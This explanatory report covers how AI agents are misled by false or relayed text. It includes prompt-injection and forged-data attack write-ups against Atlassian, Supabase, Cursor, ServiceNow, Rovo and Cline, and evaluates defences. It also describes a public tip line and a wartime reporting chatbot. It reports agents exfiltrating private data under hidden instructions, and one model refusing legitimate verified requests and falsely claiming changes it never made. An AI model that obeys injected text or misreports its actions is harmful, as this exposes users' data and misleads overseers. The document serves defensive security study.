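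Text can also affect a model's decision without providing any facts about it. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave eight models 24 everyday choices between a more and a less cautious action, such as whether to run an extra check. Before some of the choices, the model read an account of things going badly or well elsewhere, which added no facts about the choice itself. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action about 50% of the time without an account, and almost never after reading about failures. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 83% of the time after reading about good results, up from 41%.

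A change in caution isn't necessarily a mistake, so Zheng and colleagues also tested five open models on choices with a right answer. In one task, the models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. That probability rose by 19 percentage points when the reviews praised the wrong product and by 17 when they criticised it, so most of the effect came from mentioning the product at all. In another task, passages about unrelated everyday activities made the models more likely to accept false claims about wind energy. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 percentage points more than acceptance of true ones, but the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims, so that rate had less room to rise.

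The GPT and Claude models answered with reasoning switched off, so they may do better in normal use. However, turning on reasoning for Qwen3-32B, one of the open models, made the accounts affect its choices more, especially the positive ones. None of the accounts contained an instruction, so a defence against hidden instructions would not block them. The caller could exploit this by telling the manager true stories about people trapped in broken lifts. If the manager added them to the ticket, they might make the agent more willing to open the door, even though they would be no evidence that a crew was coming.

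### Bad advice in practical tasks

In most experiments so far, models gave answers, estimates or choices on paper. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) let an adviser influence agents that were carrying out tasks. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In ten of the 24 tasks, the agent had to find the best deal among real online listings while avoiding real scams. In another ten, it had to choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. In the other four, it had to find a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses.

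The adviser was another language model, GPT-5, which knew the correct solution and saw what the agent saw. Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice reduced it by 40.6 points, to about 31%. The average fall was 50 points on the web tasks, 46 on the listings and 26 on the code. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the largest individual fall (75 points on the web tasks) and the smallest (10 points on the code). The 75-point figure is very uncertain because there were only four web tasks.

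Robinson and colleagues then had the models rate the recommended actions from −1, for one that would defeat the purpose of the task, to 1, for the best possible one. The malicious adviser's recommendations averaged −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54. The models could therefore usually recognise a bad recommendation when asked to rate it, but, as with the impossible statistics, they did not reliably use this ability when making the decision.

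An AI adviser that has the answer and tailors each message to mislead the agent is a harder test than a deceived manager's report. The manager is not trying to persuade anyone, and she may leave out details that would make the caller's story more convincing. But it was clear to the tested agents that the suggestions came from an outside adviser, and they could see the listings or code. The building's agent has more reason to trust the manager and less chance to check the facts.

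### Whether remedies improve judgement or only increase suspicion

Basta and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check its answer, and to change the answer only if an argument or fact held up. With this prompt, Llama gave in to 11% of users who were wrong but claimed expertise, down from 97%. But it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%.

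With the prompt, GPT-6 Luna yielded to wrong users who sent the same kind of message in 0.7% of conversations instead of 6.7%, and to right users in 32% instead of 61%. Its criterion c rose from 0.60 to 1.40, while its sensitivity d′ hardly changed. The prompt prevented six mistakes for every 100 wrong users and blocked 29 corrections for every 100 right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong users, the prompt would be worthwhile only if yielding to a wrong user did nearly five times as much harm as ignoring a right one.

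The prompt also includes an instruction to accept facts about the user's own situation that only the user could know. This is sensible, since a support agent can't question everything a customer says about herself. But the instruction might well cover a manager's report that a crew is coming to her building.

Pradhan and Goley tested a checklist that named the exact statistical flaws to look for, which a real defender would rarely know in advance. They measured reliance on the dissenting source with an index that is 0 when the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 when it matches the dissenter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checklist reduced the index from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones. The researchers call the overall result blanket scepticism. That label seems too harsh for the three models that relied less on both kinds of evidence,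 because in all three, reliance fell more for the impossible kind. The checklist made two of the other models rely more on both kinds.

Misleading text can have less effect on a model even if the model is no better at judging it. When Zheng and colleagues added a reminder to evaluate material critically, the effect of reading about failures fell by about 37%. But the reminder also made the models more cautious when they had read nothing, which left less room for accounts of failure to increase their caution. The reminder did not reduce the effect of positive accounts.

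Wan and colleagues used a separate model, the analyst, to check evidence for deceptive intent. The analyst described the evidence's apparent purpose, such as misleading through selective citation, and put a warning in front of the evidence. Belief in the false claims fell by an average of 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models. GPT-4.1 was the most effective analyst, but it had also written the evidence.

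To show that a model can recognise the intent behind fabricated evidence, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the evidence as directly supporting, indirectly supporting or opposing its claim. GPT-5 put about 99% of it in the two supporting categories. This doesn't show that GPT-5 can recognise deception, because honest evidence also supports its claim. The main results cover only false claims, but calculating d′ or knowing how much useful evidence the warnings would discredit also requires a matching figure for true claims.

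Robinson and colleagues built a more structured defence, a program they call a vigilance harness. It queries the model three times in separate contexts, so that the adviser's wording can't influence every answer. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice, giving a value *v*. The third asks what the model would do with no advice at all. The harness treats the rating as evidence about the adviser, taking (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood that the adviser is benevolent. It then uses Bayes' rule to update λ, its running estimate of how useful the adviser is:

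P = (1 + *v*)λ / [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + α|*v*|(P − λ)

The constant α, which the researchers set to 0.5, limits how far one rating can move the estimate. If the adviser and the model recommend different actions, the harness follows the adviser only when λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. A rating of −0.5 lowers λ to about 0.44, and the harness ignores the advice. A rating of 0.54, the average for helpful advice, raises λ only to about 0.57, so the harness ignores that advice too. When the agent makes only one decision, as in the listings and code tasks, the harness follows an adviser who disagrees with the model only if the rating is above about 0.89.

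The harness raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 points and lowered it under helpful advice by 17.2. These averages imply success rates of about 67% with a malicious adviser and 74% with a helpful one, compared with 71% for an agent with no adviser. The harness therefore seems to have kept only about 3 of the 20 points that helpful advice had added, although Robinson and colleagues describe it as largely retaining the benefits of good advice. Warning the model that the advice might be manipulative was less effective, raising success by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowering it by 15.6 under helpful advice.

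The harness would also work poorly for the lift ticket. It requires the model to judge the recommended action without the adviser's message, which the model can do when it has the code in front of it. Without the ticket, the building's agent has no reason to open the loading bay at night, so it would rate that action low whether or not a crew was coming.

Schuster and colleagues got a more selective improvement by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They showed it a table twice and rewarded it for giving the same answers as the original model gave when shown the table once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. It also worked on types of source absent from the training data. The approach is promising because it corrects a specific error instead of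 lowering trust in general. But the training used exact copies of a table, and three deceived employees would probably describe the caller's story in different words.

### Why the account-recovery rule held

Basta and colleagues also tested their seven models as customer-support agents, with much better results. Each model could change the email address on an account, but its instructions allowed this only when the support system reported that the customer had entered a valid verification code. Scripted customers applied pressure similar to that in the exam questions. Five of the models each had 960 conversations without valid verification and never made the change, while they did make it for at least 98% of verified requests. The five included DeepSeek and Llama, which had yielded readily on the exam questions.

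The two smallest models had trouble. Ministral 3B made the change in 36% of unverified conversations where the customer claimed authority, but in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely acted without verification, but it refused half of the verified customers. In 20% of verified conversations, it falsely said it had made the change.

The five successful models could decide each case using a single line from the support system, which they were instructed to treat as authoritative, so they didn't have to judge whether the customer was honest. Because that line separated the cases they had to accept from those they had to refuse, *H* could be close to 100% while *F* was zero.

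An explicit rule may not be enough by itself. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the models in Zheng and colleagues' product test, where the prompt contained a clear rule and all the necessary facts, but irrelevant reviews still made it more likely to choose the wrong product. That rule required comparing several specifications and prices, whereas the account rule depended on one field. The product test also measured the model's immediate preference between two answers, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that models follow a rule more reliably when one trusted field decides the outcome than when they have to weigh several pieces of text.

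All the support conversations came from 30 scenarios built on one template. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of account requests, a model that never failed in them could still fail in up to about 10% of new ones. They were narrower than a random sample, so they may have missed weaknesses in the five models.

The rule also stops only people who lack a valid code. Basta and colleagues treated every verified customer's request as legitimate, so they did not test what happens when a fraudster persuades a customer to request the change. That bank customer would enter her code correctly, just as the facilities manager logs in as herself.

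### The same lie from a stranger and from a colleague

None of these six studies reports giving a model the same false claim once from a stranger and once through a trusted colleague. Schuster and colleagues come closest by attributing the same information to different types of source, but nobody in their test passes on what someone else said. The users in Basta and colleagues' study speak for themselves, and the adviser in Robinson and colleagues' study is an outsider. It is therefore unclear how much the manager's standing would add to the credibility of the caller's story.

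A direct test could send claims like the one about the lift crew to an agent in three ways: from the caller, from the manager as a statement of fact, and from the manager with the words "a man on the phone says". Half of the claims would be true, so researchers could calculate d′ and c for each version. An agent should probably be readier to act when the manager reports something as fact, because she may have checked it. If it were just as ready to act when she made clear that she was only repeating a stranger's claim, it would be trusting the stranger as much as it trusts her.

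The researchers could also give the agent access to the lift firm's list of jobs and record how often it checked the list before unlocking the door. An agent that checked when a stranger wrote, but not when the manager did, would look careful in an ordinary security test but still open the loading bay for anyone who could deceive the manager.

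## Instructions hidden in material that a trusted colleague passes on

The facilities manager might pass on text that someone else wrote, such as the emailed work order with a hidden instruction for AI systems to make the caller a permanent keyholder. The agent then has to judge whether the work order is true and recognise that the hidden instruction is not a request from the manager.

Language models can't do the second part reliably, because they receive instructions and outside text in a single prompt. Database programmers had a similar problem, SQL injection, and solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C explains that prompts have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions, or tell it which text is data, but he thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever prevent prompt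 injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

Hidden instructions are more dangerous when a trusted colleague passes them on, because the model may treat them as her own requests. It may also act with her permissions, which are usually much wider than those of whoever wrote the instructions.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging information, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

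Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

An agent that reads a customer's message for an employee is in much the same position as the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because a model may always mistake the customer's text for the employee's wishes, whereas engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. He advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which anyone whose text the agent reads can use every tool the agent has.

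### An outsider's ticket at Atlassian's service desk

The security company Cato Networks demonstrated this on Atlassian's service-desk software in June 2025. A month earlier, Atlassian had released a server that lets AI models work with its products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and tools. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes how an outsider files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI system. A support engineer then asks a model, one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, to handle the ticket. The model follows the instructions using the engineer's access. It collects internal data that the outsider could not open and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

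The outsider needs no password and never connects to the AI system. He also has less persuading to do than the man who phones the facilities manager. The manager must believe that a lift crew is coming before she files her ticket, but the support engineer only has to ask for a summary of the outsider's ticket, which she doesn't have to believe and may not have read.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack that they did not carry out. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request containing hidden instructions. When a product manager answers the request with an AI template, the instructions make the agent add a comment to every open issue, with a link to what looks like an internal document. The next day a tester clicks the link and downloads malware. The agent's comment deceives this second employee because it appears in her own company's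 system, which she trusts.

Atlassian published an undated note to customers about such risks that does not mention Cato. In it, Atlassian calls the use of AI programs with its MCP server "a customer-elected action" and advises customers to give the AI as little access as possible, require human approval for changes, vet their tools and keep logs. In a blog post with the same title as Cato's, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything and doubted that it could fix the problem. The server gave a model access to private data, exposed it to text from strangers, and let it post replies that strangers could read. Willison considers any tool with all three properties insecure by design. He suggested requiring a person's approval before the model posts anything an attacker might see.

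### Other products with the same weakness

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, found the same combination in a demonstration by the firm General Analysis a few weeks later. A developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets in a database hosted by Supabase. One customer's message contains instructions to fetch private data and write it where the customer can see it. The database has rules about which rows each user can read, but the agent connects through an account exempt from them.

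Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported such a leak and that the rules remained in force, although the agent "may operate at a higher privilege (as was this case)". That concession matters more than the defence, because rules that exempt the agent cannot protect data from anyone who controls the agent. The company's main advice is never to connect AI agents to a database that holds real customers' data.

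In the second Cursor case, the instructions passed through two systems before a person was involved. Many companies automatically copy customers' emails into Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work, so an outsider can create a ticket by writing to the support address. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, Cursor refused when a ticket openly asked for secret keys from the developer's files, but complied when the researcher gave the keys an innocent name and described what they looked like. In a second test, Cursor found login details for a cloud service elsewhere on the computer and prepared to send them to an outside website. It stopped for approval because the researcher had turned off automatic running as a precaution. Three days after the report, Cursor's developers replied that this was "a known issue" and that users should connect only to tools that read trusted content.

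AppOmni, a security firm, tested an attack on software from ServiceNow, another maker of service-desk software. It had a user with very few rights file a ticket with hidden instructions, which an administrator's AI agent later read. The agent could only read and sort tickets, but it recruited a second agent that could edit them. Together they copied a confidential ticket into the one the user could see, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on. The agents had the administrator's rights because she had started the conversation. ServiceNow said the product was meant to work this way and clarified its documentation.

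In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (2026), an employee uploads a document she found online to Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, and asks it to organise her tickets. Instructions hidden in the document make Rovo add internal data to a web address and open it, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The attack still worked after an administrator had turned off web search, because that setting did not remove Rovo's tool for opening web addresses. Rovo did not ask for approval, and an employee who returned to the chat would see only sensible suggestions about her tickets.

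PromptArmor says it told Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number and thanks, and heard nothing further before publishing on 5 August. Three days later, The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix. It did confirm that Atlassian had fixed the other flaw, found by the security firm Varonis, on 8 July. That flaw let a link preload instructions into Rovo's chat, where they would run with the access of any logged-in employee who clicked it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* adds that nothing in the chat showed that the text had come from the link. Colleagues could easily pass such a link to one another.

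All of these were demonstrations. They show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work or how often anyone tries them. The firms behind several of them sell protection against such attacks.

At least one real attack has used a similar route. Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, used a Claude model to sort reports about its software. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that a researcher disclosed a weakness in this system on 9 February 2026. Eight days later, an unknown attacker used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's tool, which installed another AI agent on the machine of every developer who updated within an eight-hour window. According to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow*, the attacker combined prompt injection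 with a second flaw to obtain publishing credentials. Cline said it found no evidence of exposed user data and that the added program was not malicious.

Real websites also carry such instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Neither case depended on an employee passing the material on, so the evidence for that step comes from the demonstrations.

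### False data that imitates the system's own records

An attacker can also make an agent do the wrong thing without giving it an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that a model mistakes for trustworthy data, such as the name of a message's author.

When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies a record with separate fields. The service fills in the sender's address, while the body contains whatever the sender wrote. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague's address in the sender field. Ordinary software would treat this text as the body of a single email. A language model infers the structure from how the text looks, so it may treat the forged part as a second email from the colleague. Choi and colleagues confirmed that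 ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, could be led to name the forged sender when a user asked who had written the message.

They describe the difference from ordinary prompt injection with a simple formula. A model receives instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. The attacker's text *A* always arrives as part of *U*, but the model treats it as belonging somewhere else:

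Instruction injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

Agent data injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The symbol ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same whether the agent takes on the attacker's task or continues with the user's task but uses the attacker's data.

The researchers used the second method against several commercial agents. A developer might ask a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in an online discussion. An attacker posts a comment that includes a fake second comment, made to look like the maintainer's, and the agent runs the command in the fake comment. This worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change contained a forged record showing that the agent had already inspected the code.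 The agent approved the change without reading the real code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

To measure the weakness, Choi and colleagues first gave six models 157 tests based on material such as emails, calendar entries, file lists and web pages. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were, and an attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 31% to 43% of the 112 tests that used JSON, a common format for labelled records, and in 33% to 100% of the 45 tests with web pages. The imitation didn't have to be exact, since replacing the quotation marks in the forged records with an unrelated symbol only lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate from 42% to 39%. Newer models have since replaced all six.

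In a second experiment, the researchers tested a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. They compared 108 new attacks that used forged data with 935 existing attacks that used hidden instructions. With no added defences, 49.1% of the forged-data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the hidden-instruction attacks.

Hidden instructions are still a threat. Developers have probably trained models to resist attacks like the older ones, which came from a public benchmark, but an attacker who adapts to the model can do far better, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found with their refined emails. The more reliable finding is that training a model to ignore instructions in its data does little to protect it from false data.

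### Between a hidden instruction and a false fact

Forged records make it harder to separate hidden instructions from false facts. The coding agent applies the maintainer's fix, as the developer wanted, but it is wrong about the fix's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. The false provenance is a false fact, much like the claim that a caller works for the lift firm.

The attack still depends on the model misreading its input, though. A developer looking at the discussion page would see the supposed maintainer's comment inside a stranger's comment, under the stranger's name. The facilities manager's ticket can deceive even someone who reads it correctly, since the record names her as its author and the text states what she believes. In terms of the formula, the model can put every piece of text in the right category and still be deceived into opening the loading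 bay.

In Basta and colleagues' customer-support test, the safeguard that worked well was a line from the support system confirming that the customer had entered a valid code. Forged data threatens this safeguard too, because an attacker who got the model to mistake part of his own message for that line would no longer need the code. If an agent relies on a trusted field, ordinary software therefore needs to read that field and enforce any rule based on it, so that the outcome doesn't depend on how the model interprets the text.

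### What the defences stop

Choi and colleagues ran the 108 forged-data attacks against a range of defences, all with the same GPT-5.2 agent.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The agent relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | A classifier looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Output check | A second model checks that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
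| Planning first | The agent plans its steps before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Genuine fields carry a code that attackers can't predict | 28.7% |
| Separate reader | One model reads untrusted text and another chooses actions | 25.0% |
| Data tracking, normal | Software labels data by origin and checks the labels | 23.1% |
| Permission rules | Software blocks actions that break set rules | 22.2% |
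| Data tracking, strict | As above, but it also follows indirect influence | 0% |

The four defences between 22% and 29% differ by only seven attacks, so their order means little. The input filter, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, detected none of the forged data. The output check flagged 14 attacks but gave the right reason for only one, so its warnings would have misled anyone who reviewed them. It performed poorly because the agent's actions fit the user's request.

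#### Marking untrusted text

Developers can put labels or warnings around outside text to show the model that the text is data. David C cites Microsoft research in which such marking made injection harder. Supabase wrapped database query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool. Supabase says that these warnings and other filters reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

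In a stricter kind of marking, the software adds a short random code to each genuine field name, and the prompt tells the model to trust only fields with that code. In the simple JSON tests, this reduced successful attacks to 3% or less. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, resisted one of the attacks because it already labelled the buttons on a page with random codes. Removing suspicious punctuation from outside text worked about as well on JSON, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. The models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

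In the agent test, most attacks that got past the random codes added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank history. When the user asked for the total, the agent included the false payment even though its code was wrong. If the false payment had come from a deceived bookkeeper, it would have had the right code. The facilities manager's ticket would also have the right code, because marking can identify her as the author but can't show that a stranger gave her the information.

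#### Tracking which data influenced an action

A tracking system labels each piece of data and copies the label to anything the model derives from that data. Before the agent acts, ordinary software checks the labels against a rule, such as one that blocks payments to account numbers taken from incoming emails. Choi and colleagues tested this with a system called CaMeL. In its normal mode, labels disappeared when a model extracted values from a record, which they attribute to a programming error.

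The strict mode also tracks data that affects an action indirectly, such as data that determines whether the agent acts at all. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains forged data. Over 2,000 tasks, the strict mode would prevent about one successful attack on average and cause about 1,000 legitimate tasks to fail. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did roughly 1,000 times as much harm as a failed task. That might be true of an agent that can move a company's money, but probably not of one that arranges meetings.

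Tracking starts when data enters the software, and by then the phone call to the facilities manager is over. The label on her ticket would correctly list her as the source. A rule that blocked every action based on an employee's unverified statement would stop the false lift crew, but it would also stop most real contractors. Tracking would be more useful if the ticket form recorded that the information came from a caller. The software could then keep that fact attached to the request, even if a summary left it out, and require confirmation through a second channel before unlocking the door.

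#### Separating reading from acting

In this design, one model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. It returns only specific values, such as a date or a name, to a second model that chooses the actions and never receives the text. An instruction hidden in the manager's work order would therefore not reach the model that controls the door. Forged data can still get through, because the first model may extract the wrong value and the second can't detect the error. A quarter of the attacks succeeded for this reason.

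With the lift ticket, the first model would correctly extract the firm's name, the loading bay and the hours from nine to eleven, and the second model would open the door. Planning the steps in advance has the same limitation, because looking up the contractor and unlocking the bay is a reasonable plan for a real repair.

#### Limiting permissions

Limiting an agent's access limits what it can leak or change. David C recommends lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. This would have stopped the Cato demonstration, because the outsider had no right to read internal data. AppOmni suggests dividing agents into small teams so that one that reads tickets can't recruit another with more power. In Choi and colleagues' test, permission rules cut successful attacks by more than half, and the agent still completed 81.4% of its legitimate tasks. They note that rules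 detailed enough to block every attack take a lot of work to write and maintain.

Limits also have to cover the route an attacker would use. Turning off web search in Rovo left its tool for opening web addresses available. Supabase's read-only mode stops an agent from altering the database, but Supabase warns that hidden instructions can still make the agent reveal what it reads.

If the facilities manager's agent followed a rule that tickets can never change the list of keyholders, the hidden line in the work order would have no effect. The agent would still open the loading bay, because the manager is entitled to request it. Hardy's capabilities wouldn't prevent this, since the manager would willingly supply the capability for that door. Permissions can still limit the damage, for instance by letting the agent unlock the bay for only two hours while the doors to the rest of the building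 stay locked.

#### Asking a person to approve

Atlassian, Supabase and AppOmni all recommend that someone approve an agent's more serious actions, but people tire of this quickly. Zenity Labs says developers often let Cursor run automatically because approving every step is exhausting, and Supabase warns its users about the same fatigue.

The approval request can also repeat the attacker's story. When Claude Code asked for permission to run the harmful command, it described the command as the maintainer's suggestion. A developer could have discovered the forgery by opening the original discussion, but nothing in the request gave her a reason to. In the lift crew case, the ticket contains no forgery, so the approver would need to ask the lift firm whether it had sent anyone.

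## Tip lines, citizen reports and spotters

A building's owner who knows the facilities manager can ask her where a report came from, but many larger systems take reports from thousands of strangers. An adversary can often send false reports to such a system himself, so he has less need to deceive an intermediary. Doing so helps him mainly where the system checks who is reporting, or where several honest people repeating his story would make it look well supported.

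### How ICE handles a tip

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) accepts tips about suspected crimes, such as smuggling and immigration fraud, by telephone and through a web form. Tipsters may stay anonymous. ICE's *Supporting Statement A*, a December 2025 filing about the form, estimates that the agency will receive 515,358 tips a year this way, and that each will take the tipster 11 minutes and ICE staff 30 minutes.

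Since 2 May 2025, a language model has processed web tips to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) before analysts read them. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, lists the data-analysis company Palantir as the supplier. The system uses commercial models with no extra training on ICE's data. For each tip, it writes a short English summary, whatever language the tipster used, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. Analysts see the summary before the details and can find tips in urgent categories sooner.

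An analyst then searches government databases, writes a report and sends it to the office responsible for that area and type of offence. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Tipline* (2012), a supervisor decided whether each tip was worth pursuing, and agents always verified a tip before using it as grounds for action against anyone. The tip line has since moved to different software.

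DHS rates the tool "not high-impact". *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 134 of the inventory's 238 AI uses have this rating, and that the risk management fields appear to be more than 80% empty across all entries. The rating is reasonable if analysts read every tip promptly and in full, because the model then has little effect. But the category it assigns affects which tips analysts read first, and with about 10,000 arriving each week, a tip labeled routine could wait a long time.

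A false tip could waste half an hour of an analyst's time or bring officers to an innocent person's door. It could also mislead later investigations, because in the 2012 system, tips that the supervisor rejected still went into a database that other investigators searched. An investigator could find a rejected rumour there and take it as support for a new one, much as analysts reused a known fabricator's report on Iraq.

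### What a summary of a tip can lose

Suppose someone submits this tip: "My cousin heard from a driver that the owner of the bakery on Mill Street brings people in from abroad and keeps their passports. I haven't been in there since he sacked my brother." A model might summarise it as "Mill Street bakery owner allegedly smuggles in foreign workers and confiscates their passports" and recommend classifying it as people smuggling.

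The summary would pass a check for invented facts, because everything in it comes from the tip. But it leaves out that the story passed through two people before it reached the tipster, and that the tipster may have a grudge. The word "allegedly" doesn't convey either detail, because it would also fit a tip from someone who saw the passports in a drawer.

A model asked for the main point of a tip will probably keep the accusation and drop the rest. Graeber and colleagues found this tendency in people and Hu found it in software, but neither studied ICE's system, and DHS reports no test in its entry of what the summaries omit. Translation could make this worse. Turkish, for example, can mark hearsay with a verb ending, and an English summary might lose that marking even if it translates all the facts correctly.

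The analyst can still read the original tip. Until the December 2025 revision, the form's text box held only 1,000 characters, which takes about a minute to read, so analysts had little reason to skip it. But the summary may influence how they read it. An analyst who has just read that a baker smuggles workers might treat the sacked brother as a minor detail. Whether this happens at ICE is unknown.

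ICE's revised tip form has new optional fields, including ones for a person's citizenship, vehicle, criminal charges and identification numbers. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line* (2025), these fields are for tips from law enforcement officials. They should help analysts find the right person in a database, but none is for recording how the tipster knows about the offence.

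Database searches can also make a false accusation look stronger than it is. In an example from the 2012 assessment, a tip accuses someone of trade fraud, and a commercial database shows that the person recently set up an import-export business. This confirms part of the tip, but many honest importers have also set up businesses recently. Anyone who knows the accused, or who hears a rumour from someone who does, can supply details that a search will confirm. Analysts gave Curveball's story too much credit for much the same reason.

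A tipster could also hide an instruction to the model in the text of a tip. The fixed list of categories limits the effect, but the instruction might still change the summary or move the tip into an urgent category.

### Grudges and pranks on a government hotline

Call logs from another ICE hotline, VOICE, suggest what people report. The agency opened it in April 2017 to help victims of crimes committed by immigrants. BuzzFeed News found that hundreds of callers instead used it to report ex-spouses, neighbours and business rivals whom they suspected of being in the country illegally. Jezebel's *This Is What It Looks Like When the President Asks People to Snitch on Their Neighbors*, which carries reporting by the news site Splinter, counts 1,940 calls in the first two weeks, most of them pranks.

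VOICE staff often referred callers to the tip line, and in several cases they acted as intermediaries by passing information to a field office themselves. If an employee relayed an accusation without mentioning that the accused was the caller's ex-wife, the field office would have heard it from a colleague and had less reason to suspect a grudge.

A tip from someone with a grudge can still be true. In *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE*, Marcus describes DHS encouraging people to report abusive ex-partners. The people reporting may have good reason to be angry, and may also know the facts better than anyone else. An analyst who reads only the accusation, without knowing about the relationship, can't take the anger or the knowledge into account.

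The logs include malicious tips and pranks, but the reporting on them includes no case of someone planting a rumour with an honest caller. Deceiving ICE through honest tipsters is therefore a possibility rather than a documented practice.

### eVorog and reports of Russian troops

The evidence of an adversary sending false reports is much clearer in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the interior ministry set up a Telegram chatbot to collect sightings of Russian troops. An official quoted in *Ukrainian Citizens Are Using a Bot to Help Spot Russian Troops* said that Russian bots often flooded it with disinformation and that verifying the reports took a long time.

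In March 2022 the digital ministry introduced a replacement, eVorog ("e-Enemy"), which requires users to confirm their identity through Diia, the government's app for official documents and services. Users report where they have seen Russian soldiers and equipment. By March 2025 they had sent more than 660,000 reports from occupied territory, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*. The minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, credited Diia with keeping the quality of reports high. He also said that Russia was trying to hamper the service, but didn't explain how.

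A report of troops that led to a strike on the wrong place could waste ammunition or kill civilians. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, ran a similar chatbot and says it checked reports against its own intelligence, drone operators' observations and satellite data before sending them to artillery units. eVorog also takes tips about suspected collaborators, and received more than 2,000 such tips in July 2022 alone. Ukrinform reports that each one is verified before going to the SSU. These tips probably need verification more than troop reports do, because a drone can photograph a tank but can't show whether a neighbour is secretly helping the Russians.

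Diia makes it much harder to run thousands of fake accounts, but it doesn't show whether a real user has been deceived. Russian troops could leave dummy vehicles where residents will see them, or drive a real column through a town by day and bring it back at night. A resident would sincerely report what she saw, under her own name. Drone or satellite images might show the same dummy vehicles and seem to confirm her report. The available accounts of eVorog don't describe any such case.

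Adversaries can also deceive honest reporters by cloning the chatbot they report to. The SSU warned that "the enemy" had created clones of a chatbot that Ukrainians use to report Russian attempts to recruit them for sabotage. Anyone who wrote to a clone would be sending the report to the people it was about. The ministry behind eVorog, a separate chatbot, likewise tells users to open it only from Diia or an official link, according to UNN. A clone stops a true report from arriving, which may be as useful to an adversary as planting a false one. It could also expose people who send reports from occupied territory.

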